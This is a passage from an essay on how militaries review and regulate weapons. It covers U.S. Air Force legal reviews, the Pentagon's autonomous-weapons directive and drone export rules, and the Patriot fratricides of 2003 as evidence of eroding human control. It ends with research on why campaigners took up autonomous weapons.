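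Article 36 does not define "new" either. On the usual reading, a weapon that other armies have had for decades is new to a state that buys it for the first time. According to the ICRC factsheet, a weapon modified after its initial review falls under Article 36 again, and reviewers must consider its design (the "means") together with its expected use (the "method"), since its effects result from both. In principle, then, a state cannot skip a review just because a weapon resembles an older one.

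The first question for a reviewer is whether a specific rule already bans the weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Legal Reviews of Weapons and Cyber Capabilities* (2011), an instruction to its own staff, sets out the minimum content of a review in this order:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule that the United States accepts prohibit or restrict this weapon?
2. If no rule bans it outright, is the weapon calculated to cause "superfluous injury", meaning suffering beyond what a military purpose requires?
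3. Can its users direct it at a specific military target, or would it by its nature strike soldiers and civilians alike?

A Hellfire missile should pass legal review without much trouble. No treaty bans laser-guided missiles, its warhead injures people much as other explosives do, and its laser guidance lets crews aim it. Most other precise weapons with conventional warheads should pass too.

A reviewer who wanted to go further could cite the Martens clause in the same protocol, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no agreement covers. The clause comes close to an ethical question, but it isn't on the Air Force's list of required questions.

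The 2011 instruction also allowed reviewers to consider, as non-binding precedent, that another service or another country's forces had already adopted the weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018), which replaced the instruction, narrowed this provision to other forces' legal reviews of the weapon, which are better evidence of legality than adoption alone.

### Where the aircraft drops out

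The Air Force's definition of a weapon covers devices designed to kill, injure or disable people, or to damage property. It excludes training devices and "launch platforms to include aircraft and intercontinental ballistic missiles", so a bomb counts as a weapon but the aircraft that drops it does not. The exclusion appears in both the 2011 and 2018 versions.

There is a sensible reason to exclude aircraft from these reviews. An aircraft wounds people only with the munitions it releases, so asking whether an airframe causes superfluous injury makes little sense. But the exclusion means that weapons lawyers have to examine only the munition, not the aircraft that carries it.

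The 2018 instruction partly addresses this. It defines a "weapon system" as one or more weapons together with the equipment, personnel and means of delivery they need, and says the Air Force reviews weapon systems as well as weapons. However, the required questions still refer only to "the weapon or cyber capability". A hurried reviewer could therefore assess only the missile, although a generous reading of the instruction would cover the whole combination.

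A second limit is that a review may not cover how a weapon is used. The U.S. Air Force's 2011 instruction required anyone requesting a review to describe the intended targets or the concept of operations, but it excluded "legal issues associated with employment" from the review. The unit that fires the weapon has to make sure that each attack is lawful. The Air Force relaxed this exclusion in 2018. Reviewers still need not address such issues, but may note them if they could affect an investment decision. The Air Force also made acquisition officials responsible for ensuring that lawyers review any use that earlier reviews had not reasonably contemplated. This is closer to the Red Cross approach.

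Someone must also request the review from the lawyers at headquarters. The 2011 instruction includes a sample request memo with space for a technical description, a concept of operations, test reports and video. An officer who doesn't think a project involves a new or modified weapon has no reason to send a request.

### An approved missile on an approved aircraft

Suppose lawyers have approved a laser-guided missile for use on helicopters, and the Air Force already flies a light aircraft with a pilot on board. Engineers then remove the cockpit, move the controls to a ground station and mount the missile under the wing. Applying the 2011 rules to this case shows how the method works, but it isn't evidence of what anyone did about the Predator in 2001, when the 1994 version was in force.

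The missile's existing approval still applies unless engineers modify the weapon, for example by rewriting its software for launch from a greater height or making the casing throw out more fragments. Lawyers then review the modified missile, using test results to judge whether the fragments cause needless suffering and whether the missile still goes where the laser points, and they probably approve it.

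The aircraft is classed as a launch platform, so it gets no weapons review. Other officials check that it works and is safe to fly. Treaty specialists may ask whether it meets the definition of a missile, as they did in the INF dispute.

The remaining change is the removal of the crew, which under the 2011 definitions is a change to the platform and not to a weapon. A lawyer who reviewed the whole system under the 2018 rules would notice effects of combining the parts that would not show up in a review of the missile or an inspection of the aircraft. A satellite link delays the picture on the operator's screen, which could make a moving target harder to hit, and that bears directly on whether people can aim the weapon. But an operator who can watch a house for hours is more likely to notice a family inside than a pilot who passes over it once.

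Even a review of the whole system would miss other effects. A government that risks no pilot may strike more readily and for longer, and people on the ground may live with aircraft overhead day after day. These effects depend on how political leaders choose to use the weapon, and each strike could satisfy all three of the reviewer's questions even if the campaign as a whole troubled almost everyone.

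The reviews therefore have two gaps. The first comes from dividing the system into parts, much as the American road-safety regulator did with Tesla's Autopilot, and a wider definition of "weapon" would close it. The second arises because the reviews examine whether a weapon is lawful to use at all, while a separate body of law governs when a state may use force. A wider definition would not close that gap.

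The Air Force's rules also apply only to the Air Force. George Tenet worried about who would fire the armed Predator and on whose authority. When the CIA began using it, the officials who had to answer those questions had no weapons instruction to work from.

### Changes after approval

Software makes it harder to say when a weapon has changed enough to need another legal review. The U.S. Air Force says cyber capabilities are not weapons but reviews them in a similar way. In 2018 it created an explicit exemption from repeat review for a "minor modification" to them, such as an update that helps operators deploy or control the software but does "not change the intended effects". Because the test depends on what the developers intend, an update can meet it and still change what happens on somebody else's network.

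For weapons proper, the same instruction requires review of modifications, with no stated exemption for minor ones. Read literally, it would require lawyers to review every change to guidance code, so in practice someone has to decide which changes count as modifications. A long series of small updates is hard to judge because each may look trivial compared with the one before. Reviewers can avoid this problem by comparing each update with the version lawyers originally approved rather than with the previous version. The same difficulty arises in rules on modified AI models.

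### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon does have one policy that treats autonomous weapons as a separate class. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, amended it in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that picks its own targets once activated. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

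Under Pentagon policy, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They verify, among other things, that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the system stays within limits of time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Horowitz (2025), who ran the Pentagon office that handled the policy's 2023 revision, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a person to approve each attack, though this is commonly believed.

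Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as they aim at equipment and not people;
- similar supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
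- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These weapons still have to go through testing and ordinary legal reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the testing requirement also applies to the hardware and software of the semi-autonomous systems that the directive covers. Officials are supposed to document each time they decide that an exemption applies.

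The directive is fairly strict about variants. An existing weapon needs senior review if engineers add autonomy to it, unless an exemption applies. An autonomous weapon that officials have already approved needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from those they approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version, a series of small changes can eventually require a new review. This should make it harder for developers to avoid scrutiny one upgrade at a time, although what counts as "substantially" is left to judgement, and the deputy secretary can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need.

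An armed Predator would not have triggered the Pentagon's special review. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by laser, and a remotely piloted aircraft whose crew picks every target is at most semi-autonomous. The review covers weapons that select targets without a human, whereas the arguments about drones were mostly about people selecting targets from far away.

The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also depends on how troops use them. Homing missiles that find a target after launch count as semi-autonomous if tactics and training make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone, even though the weapons can act autonomously.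 There is a case for this, because how people use a weapon affects how dangerous it is, but doctrine is easier to change than hardware. The directive makes commanders responsible for getting senior approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption, so in wartime the safeguard depends on the people with the strongest reason to want the extra capability.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a different omission. They argue that officials look for autonomy in the drone or the munition, while the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets may soon be making the decision. This is the platform problem again, but the part left out is software rather than an aircraft. Bondar and Mande consider a definition of an autonomous weapon that stops at the munition out of date, and want it to cover "any agent"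 that selects and engages targets, including software that commands other weapons. They want the United States to field such software sooner, not to restrain its use.

How well senior review works is hard to judge because the Pentagon discloses little about it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the process, and that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs it. A working group can now advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. Later in 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials had repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons with reporters. The absence of known reviews could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, that the reviews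 were secret, or that developers designed weapons to avoid needing review, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision's flowchart and working group had turned a vague process into one officials could follow, without major new limits on what they could build. Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

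A larger revision may follow. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The stated reason was how quickly AI is changing, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. An order earlier in the year had implied that the department would reassess its restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Yearly reviews could keep the category up to date with the technology, but they also give officials a regular opportunity to narrow it.

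### Missile or aircraft, for export

Removing the crew from an aircraft matters little in an Air Force weapons review but much more in export control. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement that the United States and six allies announced in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its strictest class, Category I, covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting them. The guidelines exclude crewed aircraft, even a bomber that could deliver the same bomb over the same distance.

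The Predator's payload was too small for Category I, but its larger successor, the Reaper, qualifies, which puts it in the same class as a ballistic missile. This classification made sense in 1987, though it looks odd today. The regime's designers were thinking about nuclear delivery, and a large drone was another way to get a warhead to a city without a pilot.

In July 2020, after failing to persuade the other members to change the rules, the Trump administration reinterpreted them on its own. It announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, where governments decide case by case. Speed is not part of the Category I definition. The change covered the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, but the administration kept cruise missiles under the stricter rule. In September 2025 the State Department went further,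 announcing that it would review exports of advanced military drones much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft, rather than as missiles.

Supporters of these changes reasonably argued that a Reaper, unlike a missile, takes off, lands and flies again. They also noted that China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, was selling armed drones to governments the United States had turned down. Critics replied that if one member can reinterpret the rules to suit its exports, others can do the same with systems that worry the United States more. The aircraft itself had not changed. For years the American government had told Russia that armed drones were not missiles under the INF Treaty, while restricting sales of the larger ones under the regime. These positions were legally consistent because each agreement has its own definition of a missile.

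### Why lawyers keep reviews narrow

Military lawyers have good reasons for confining a weapons review to a few questions. The law of war mostly judges what a weapon does and how people use it. If a crewed jet can lawfully fire a missile at an ammunition depot, it's hard to see why firing the same missile from a drone piloted from Nevada would be unlawful. Nor does having a crew aboard make an unlawful attack lawful. Political leaders should decide whether a government fights in a country at all, and an acquisition lawyer reviewing a test report is badly placed to make that decision.

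Air forces also change radios, fuel tanks, sensors and code so often that a full review of every change would either stop the work or reduce the review to paperwork that nobody reads. Broad categories can also draw scrutiny to familiar weapons. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the usual definition of an autonomous weapon already covers "mundane platforms" that have existed for decades, and critics should look for actual problems and stop "chasing phantom concerns". If the Pentagon gave every defensive gun that can fire on incoming missiles the same scrutiny as an experimental attack drone, it would spend much of its review effort on the guns.

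This is a good argument against reviewing everything, but a few changes, named in advance, could still always require a new review. Directive 3000.09 does this for changes in algorithms, targets and environments. The Air Force could do the same for removing the crew from an armed aircraft, which happens rarely enough that the extra work would be small.

The argument that this is political leaders' job is harder to answer, because it is correct. But those leaders have no procedure that prompts them to do it. A weapons lawyer who expected a drone to make strikes easier to order could mention this under the 2018 rules if it seemed likely to affect an investment decision. But the note would go to the people deciding whether to buy the aircraft, and they would probably see easier strikes as a reason to buy it.

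## How weapons already in use set the standard for later ones

Governments use weapons reviews and arms treaties to record what they will accept. Armed forces also decide what is acceptable, less visibly, by how they design weapons, train crews and fire. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that these routine practices can create norms, or shared standards of acceptable conduct, before anyone debates them.

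Most research on norms studies open argument, in which campaigners persuade governments to sign something. Bode and Huelss also study what people repeatedly do. They separate fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation. They think procedures can shape principles, although people usually assume that procedures put principles into effect. In their view, what soldiers find efficient can gradually fix what a principle means. For example, an engineer can do little with the principle that people must control the use of force until somebody decides whether having six seconds to press "stop" counts as control.

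Bode and Huelss claim that routine use creates a status quo which later critics have to argue against. They accept that norms of this kind fall well short of customary international law, which needs widespread state practice and a belief that the law requires or permits it. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, Bode and Huelss (2021) call such practices "non-deliberative" because the people involved seldom put them into words.

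For automated weapons, the argument is roughly as follows. Engineers automate a function for a narrow defensive purpose because people are too slow to perform it. Operators who used to aim the weapon now supervise it. This arrangement mostly works, and investigations of its failures tend to blame an operator, so the arrangement comes to seem normal. Designers, buyers and diplomats then compare the next system with this one and forget the earlier manual weapon.

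### Six seconds on a ship

Air defence is the best test of this, because navies and armies have automated it for about half a century. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles that flew low over the water. Existing defences reacted too slowly to stop such missiles, so the US Navy adopted Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 as a ship's last line of defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the most detailed study of how such systems affect human control, reports that the makers had produced more than 850 of them for over twenty states by 2017.

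A system like this detects an object by radar and works out its speed and course. It checks whether the object is entering a protected zone, ranks the threats if there are several, and fires. In manual mode a person authorises the shot. In automatic mode the system goes through the whole sequence within limits people set beforehand, and the person watching can only call it off.

Bode and Watts report a reaction time of around six seconds, from detection to firing, for several guns and short-range missile systems of this type. An operator relying on radar sees a moving mark on a screen, without seeing the thing itself. Thales, which makes a short-range missile system called Crotale, has said as much while advertising an upgrade: radar shows whether something is keeping to its flight plan, and the new infrared camera shows whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. (So an upgrade can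 also give operators back some of what they need to judge.)

Nobody can deliberate much in six seconds. But the captain has already decided to switch the gun to automatic, and may have decided carefully, knowing which aircraft are nearby and expecting an attack. Whether that decision is enough depends on how well the captain anticipated what the gun will encounter.

### Patriot, from forbidden mode to routine

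The Patriot is the US Army's main missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and eighteen countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a candid account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, explains that the Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

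Hawley asked an engineer at one of the Patriot's main contractors where the logic for its automatic mode had come from. The contractor had adapted it from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war there would have been few reasons to hesitate before firing. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are much easier to misidentify. Early studies that Hawley took part in found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

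Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq was firing Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft, but the Patriots didn't shoot any down. Officials credited them with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the overall figure below 9 per cent.

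The Army nonetheless came home impressed. "Self-congratulation led to complacency," Hawley writes, and complacency led to reliance on the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper urging caution and raised the matter with the people who developed the system and its training, without success. Over the next decade the Army cut crew training and staffed crews with less experienced people. In 1984 the Army had told crews to avoid the automatic mode, but by 2003 it had become the normal way to use the system, and there is no sign of a public decision to make that change.

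On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* says the Americans mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery itself seemed to be under attack. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence, and that a failure in the equipment that identifies the Tornado as friendly had contributed.

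The crew had about one minute to decide. The computer had labelled a track as a missile, the track had not answered an electronic query, and the rules allowed the crew to fire. They apparently didn't know that the labelling was unreliable, although the Army did. The computer's criteria were also based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The British inquiry, as Bode and Watts quote it, found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision. By this account, a person launched the missile, but relied on a wrong label from the computer that nobody had the time or knowledge to doubt.

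Commanders then tried to restore human judgement. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. But in automatic mode, readying a launcher amounted to permission to fire, so the precaution created a new way to fire by accident. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

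Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that campaign were against friendly aircraft. A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

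The Army did, however, start requiring Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from an Air Force controller before engaging. According to Hawley, this took the system "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave so little time. Bode and Watts put this in a footnote and conclude that no fundamental rethink followed. Their conclusion is reasonable, since the automatic mode survived and training changed little. But the rule change deserves more weight than they give it, because it shows that an army can tighten a practice after a failure even when doing so makes a weapon less useful.

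### Twenty-eight systems

To find out whether the Patriot was typical, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated: eleven short-range systems such as Phalanx, eleven that defend a wider area, and six for ballistic missiles. They recorded how upgrades had changed each one. Nobody can measure human control directly, so where they could find the figures, they used each system's reaction time in automatic mode and the number of targets it can handle at once as substitutes. Russia's S-400, for example, reportedly reacts in nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets.

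They then studied four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Besides the Patriot, these were the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people; the Buk that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014; and the Tor-M1 that hit a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

Bode and Watts's main finding is that successive upgrades have turned operators from active controllers into monitors, whose remaining job is smaller but harder. An operator with little to do loses track of the situation, but must still notice within seconds when the machine is wrong. They hold that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets, including its known faults, understand what is happening around them, and can question the machine's output. They conclude that in some situations operators meet none of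 these conditions and human control has become "meaningless".

The catalogue is rougher evidence than the case studies. It relies on public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and Bode and Watts call its entries indicative. Reaction time measures how fast the machine can react, not how long a person had, and a system that can run automatically may seldom do so. Rules of engagement would show how the systems are used in practice, but they are mostly secret. The case studies are all failures, so they can't show how often supervision works.

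The failures also had different causes. The Patriot crews trusted their computer too much. On the Vincennes, the computer tracked the airliner's altitude correctly but the crew disregarded it, so more trust would have helped. In Tehran, the operator tried but failed to reach his superiors for authorisation, and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. Bode and Watts think he was probably in manual mode, so that case is better evidence about haste and poor communications than about automation. Still, in each case a person had formal authority over the shot but lacked something needed to use it well.

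### Weapons that go looking

A loitering munition circles over an area until a target is found, then destroys itself by hitting it. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, attacks radars by homing in on their signals. James Farrant and Christopher Ford, two lawyers cited by Bode and Watts, call close-in guns the "first wave" of autonomous weapons and put the Harpy in the second.

This grouping can lead people to accept the Harpy because they accepted Phalanx, though the two are used differently. Phalanx stays on its ship and shoots at something already coming towards it. The Harpy flies to a place where its users expect radars and may attack one they didn't know was there, with people working beside it. The justification for automating Phalanx was that a sailor had only seconds to react, which doesn't apply to a weapon built to wait. There are other reasons for automating the Harpy, such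 as radars that soon switch off and enemies who jam radio links. They may be good ones, but the acceptance of Phalanx didn't rest on them.

Israel Aerospace Industries followed it with the Harop, which the company advertises as able to find, identify, attack and destroy targets. In April 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly used one against a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh, killing seven people. Bode and Huelss cite the attack as a case of a system with an autonomous mode being used in combat, but an operator probably picked out the bus, because the autonomous mode they mention homes in on radar signals, which a bus doesn't give off. The attack shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a person or the weapon chose the target when the weapon allows either.

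By the end of 2021, loitering munitions were merging with ordinary armed drones. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) describes a hybrid of drone and air-launched munition appearing alongside established loitering munitions. Both sides in Ukraine have since used loitering munitions with autonomous and possibly AI-based targeting functions, according to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, which summarises results from a European research project led by Bode. It is much less clear how often crews there let the weapon choose its target. Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examine these weapons from the 1980s onwards and urge states to regulate autonomous weapons without delay. Newer versions of the Patriot can shoot down loitering munitions, and the case for letting the Patriot run automatically grows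 stronger as more munitions arrive together.

### Human control in 2025 and 2026

Bode (2025) observes that a sufficient level of human control has become a recognised principle across several international initiatives. The results published by CORDIS, which run to January 2025, describe a different norm in practice. This norm has a "minimum quality", in that it gives people a reduced role in particular decisions to use force and treats the reduction as normal. In an interview for *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode said that supervisors sometimes have as little as ten seconds to accept or reject a target, which is hardly enough to check it independently.

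A follow-up project asked 47 specialists, including soldiers, lawyers and engineers, how to do better. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) reports their answers, including a warning against reducing human decisions to a veto or nominal approval. The project defines human agency as the capacity to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that makes a difference. The tactical director in 2003 had plenty of authority but didn't meet the first part of this definition, because he didn't foresee that his order would fire a missile.

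These findings are less independent than they look because Bode leads both projects. The specialists were volunteers giving their views on what ought to happen. New measurements of what operators do in combat are scarce because armed forces keep them secret.

### Norm or habit?

Similar behaviour doesn't prove that a norm exists. Twenty-eight air defence systems may resemble one another because they all have to stop fast missiles. If researchers infer the norm from the behaviour and then use it to explain the behaviour, the explanation is circular. Other evidence is needed, such as people criticising or excusing departures from the practice, continuing it after the original reason has gone, or citing it to justify something else.

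Criticism of departures from earlier practice partly supports the opposite conclusion. When the Army board wanted to reprimand an officer for failing to stop a missile, it was applying the old expectation that a person is in charge, even though the conditions for meeting that expectation no longer existed. Loitering munitions may be an example of a practice that has outlived its reasons, but there are also separate reasons for using them.

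There is better evidence that people cite existing systems as a standard. Bode and Watts point to a 1987 American law on missile defence that allows lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision", and they read it as covering the Patriot. Nobody defined the phrase. According to Hawley, the Army can satisfy the requirement for human control with little more than a "warm body" at the console. In this case, a procedure does seem to have determined what a principle means, much as Bode and Huelss predicted.

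In 2014 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that a human assessed every target in British operations. He said a human also acquired the target, except with a few defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun, which still needed a person to authorise firing. He was answering a question about autonomous weapons, and he treated Phalanx as an exception that did not need justifying. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on such weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "thus seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Phalanx therefore serves as a standard for sufficient control even among opponents of autonomous weapons.

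The campaign gave reasons, however: the systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they shoot at munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. This was a considered public judgement, not quite the silent acceptance that the theory describes. Stronger evidence would be a procurement file showing that an official approved limited supervision for a new weapon because the Patriot already had it, but governments rarely publish such files.

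### Outside the subject, or a model for it

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. CORDIS reports that some states ignore existing systems in these talks, some say these systems are a separate matter because they have human operators, and others hold them up as "best practices".

Some definitions of autonomous weapons exclude weapons already in use. Britain has defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no ship's gun can do. There are respectable motives for leaving the guns out, since governments don't want a treaty that would disarm their ships and campaigners want a treaty that governments will sign. But the exclusion also means that negotiators don't have to explain what Patriot operators could see in 2003.

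It's hard to hold both of the remaining positions, that air defence is a separate matter and that it is a model of good practice. If it is separate, diplomats can learn nothing about autonomous weapons from its record. Anyone who treats it as a model has to discuss the Tornado and the F-18 along with the successes.

Defenders of the existing systems have a serious case. These weapons are mainly defensive, a person supervises them, and states may lawfully use them. They react faster than people can, and a briefing from the British Parliament's research office, POST, notes that they have been in service for more than twenty years. A warship without one is roughly as exposed to missiles as the Eilat was when missiles sank it in 1967. None of the four failures that Bode and Watts examine involved Phalanx, the system defenders cite most often. Such long experience is evidence in the systems' favour,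 and a theory that treats every accepted practice as a loss of control cannot be used to distinguish good practices from bad ones.

But that evidence concerns a gun at sea that shoots at missiles. The Patriot got into trouble because its makers used logic meant for one setting in another, and the labels "defensive" and "supervised" applied to it throughout. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself. A clean record can also mislead if nobody counts the near misses. By March 2003, the Army had twelve years of apparently reassuring experience since the Patriot's automatic mode was first used in war, and it had responded by training its crews less.

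## Why campaigners take up some weapons and pass over others

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) became the most influential organisation yet to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that they would lack the human qualities that help to restrain the killing of civilians. Its arms director, Steve Goose, wanted action "before killer robots cross the line from science fiction to feasibility" (Common Dreams, 2012). Navy ships had already carried guns that could fire automatically for thirty-two years. A few academics had been asking for much the same thing as Human Rights Watch since 2004, but the groups that usually campaign against weapons had shown almost no interest.

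No rule requires campaigners to examine any particular weapon, and there are always more weapons they could take up than their staff can handle. Three bodies of research offer explanations of how they choose.

### The gatekeepers

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2011) compared two weapons that international norms already prohibited, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that no major group was seriously considering, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. Armed forces had widely used landmines and depleted uranium, a dense metal in armour-piercing shells that critics say has harmed the health of thousands of people. Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons were still prospects when people first proposed banning them. A lack of victims therefore can't be the whole reason campaigners neglect a weapon, since blinding lasers were banned despite it.

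Carpenter argues that a few well-connected "gatekeeper" organisations largely decide which issues campaigners take up. Governments listen to them and smaller groups follow them, so an issue seldom spreads until one of them adopts it, however hard others have pushed it. For weapons, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she called their presence or absence "the single most important variable" in whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent.

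From 2007 she followed three campaigns. One wanted armed forces to make amends to civilians they harmed in lawful operations, another wanted to ban the circumcision of infant boys, and the third opposed autonomous weapons. She interviewed leading campaigners and attended campaign events, as she describes in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Starting early let her record what gatekeepers said while they were still refusing an issue, which is better evidence than their memories of the refusal after a campaign has succeeded.

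Carpenter, Duygulu, Montgomery and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, also ran focus groups with people who work in this field. Participants gave five kinds of reason for taking up an issue: who was proposing it, what their own organisation was like, the political context, the issue itself, and relations among the organisations and issues in their network. But when they judged specific proposals, they talked mostly about the issue itself and the network.

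Gatekeepers look for an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, emotional appeal and a clear problem with a credible solution, according to E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's 2014 book, *"Lost" Causes*. They also want an issue that differs from their existing work, but not by too much. The campaign against infant circumcision failed to meet several of these criteria. The perpetrators were parents, the World Health Organization was promoting circumcision to protect against HIV, and human rights groups were already working on female genital mutilation, widely considered far worse. The newer issue's resemblance to a graver problem seems to have made it look minor.

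The weak point in this explanation is the requirement that an issue be different but not too different. Almost any choice campaigners make will fit it after the fact, unless someone says in advance how much difference is too much.

### "You don't need a norm for science fiction"

In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began calling on governments to agree a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. One of them was Robert Sparrow, who had also studied the rhetoric of nanotechnology. They sought support from the large disarmament organisations, but Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross declined to take up the issue at first.

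When Carpenter asked leading campaigners about autonomous weapons in 2009, many were bemused. They told her that people in war zones faced much more serious threats and that nobody had yet built or deployed such weapons. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," said one, whom she quoted on the blog Duck of Minerva. As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda.

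These campaigners neglected autonomous weapons because they seemed too new, whereas an explanation based on precedent would predict the opposite. Someone who saw them as the next version of Phalanx or the Patriot would hardly have called them science fiction. The academics' descriptions of armed robots made the weapons sound like a separate class, and for several years this gave busy people a reason to wait.

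In Carpenter's account, things began to change in September 2011, when the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed the weapons in a speech in San Remo. A much bigger change came after Human Rights Watch published its report. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and thirty groups sent people to a London conference the following April. This speed is good evidence for her theory, since the academics had been making their case for years and the most visible change was in who was making it.

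Human Rights Watch also redefined the issue. People had been confusing autonomous weapons with drones, and their objections ranged from poor aim to the danger that robots would make war more likely. The report classified weapons by whether a human chose each target, supervised the machine or had no part in the decision, and it concentrated on the last group. It put the protection of civilians first, which Carpenter thought was the argument most likely to persuade humanitarian lawyers and armed forces. When a reader of her blog objected that this left out deeper reasons for opposing robotic war, she replied that campaigners often choose the part of an argument that will work on a particular audience.

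The report's definition left out armed drones, which had been used to kill people for eleven years. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, Carpenter asked why campaigners had passed over drones, which already had "widespread resonance in the public eye", for a weapon that didn't exist and that the public barely knew about. Her evidence suggests that public interest alone does not get a weapon onto the agenda.

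### Careers and expertise

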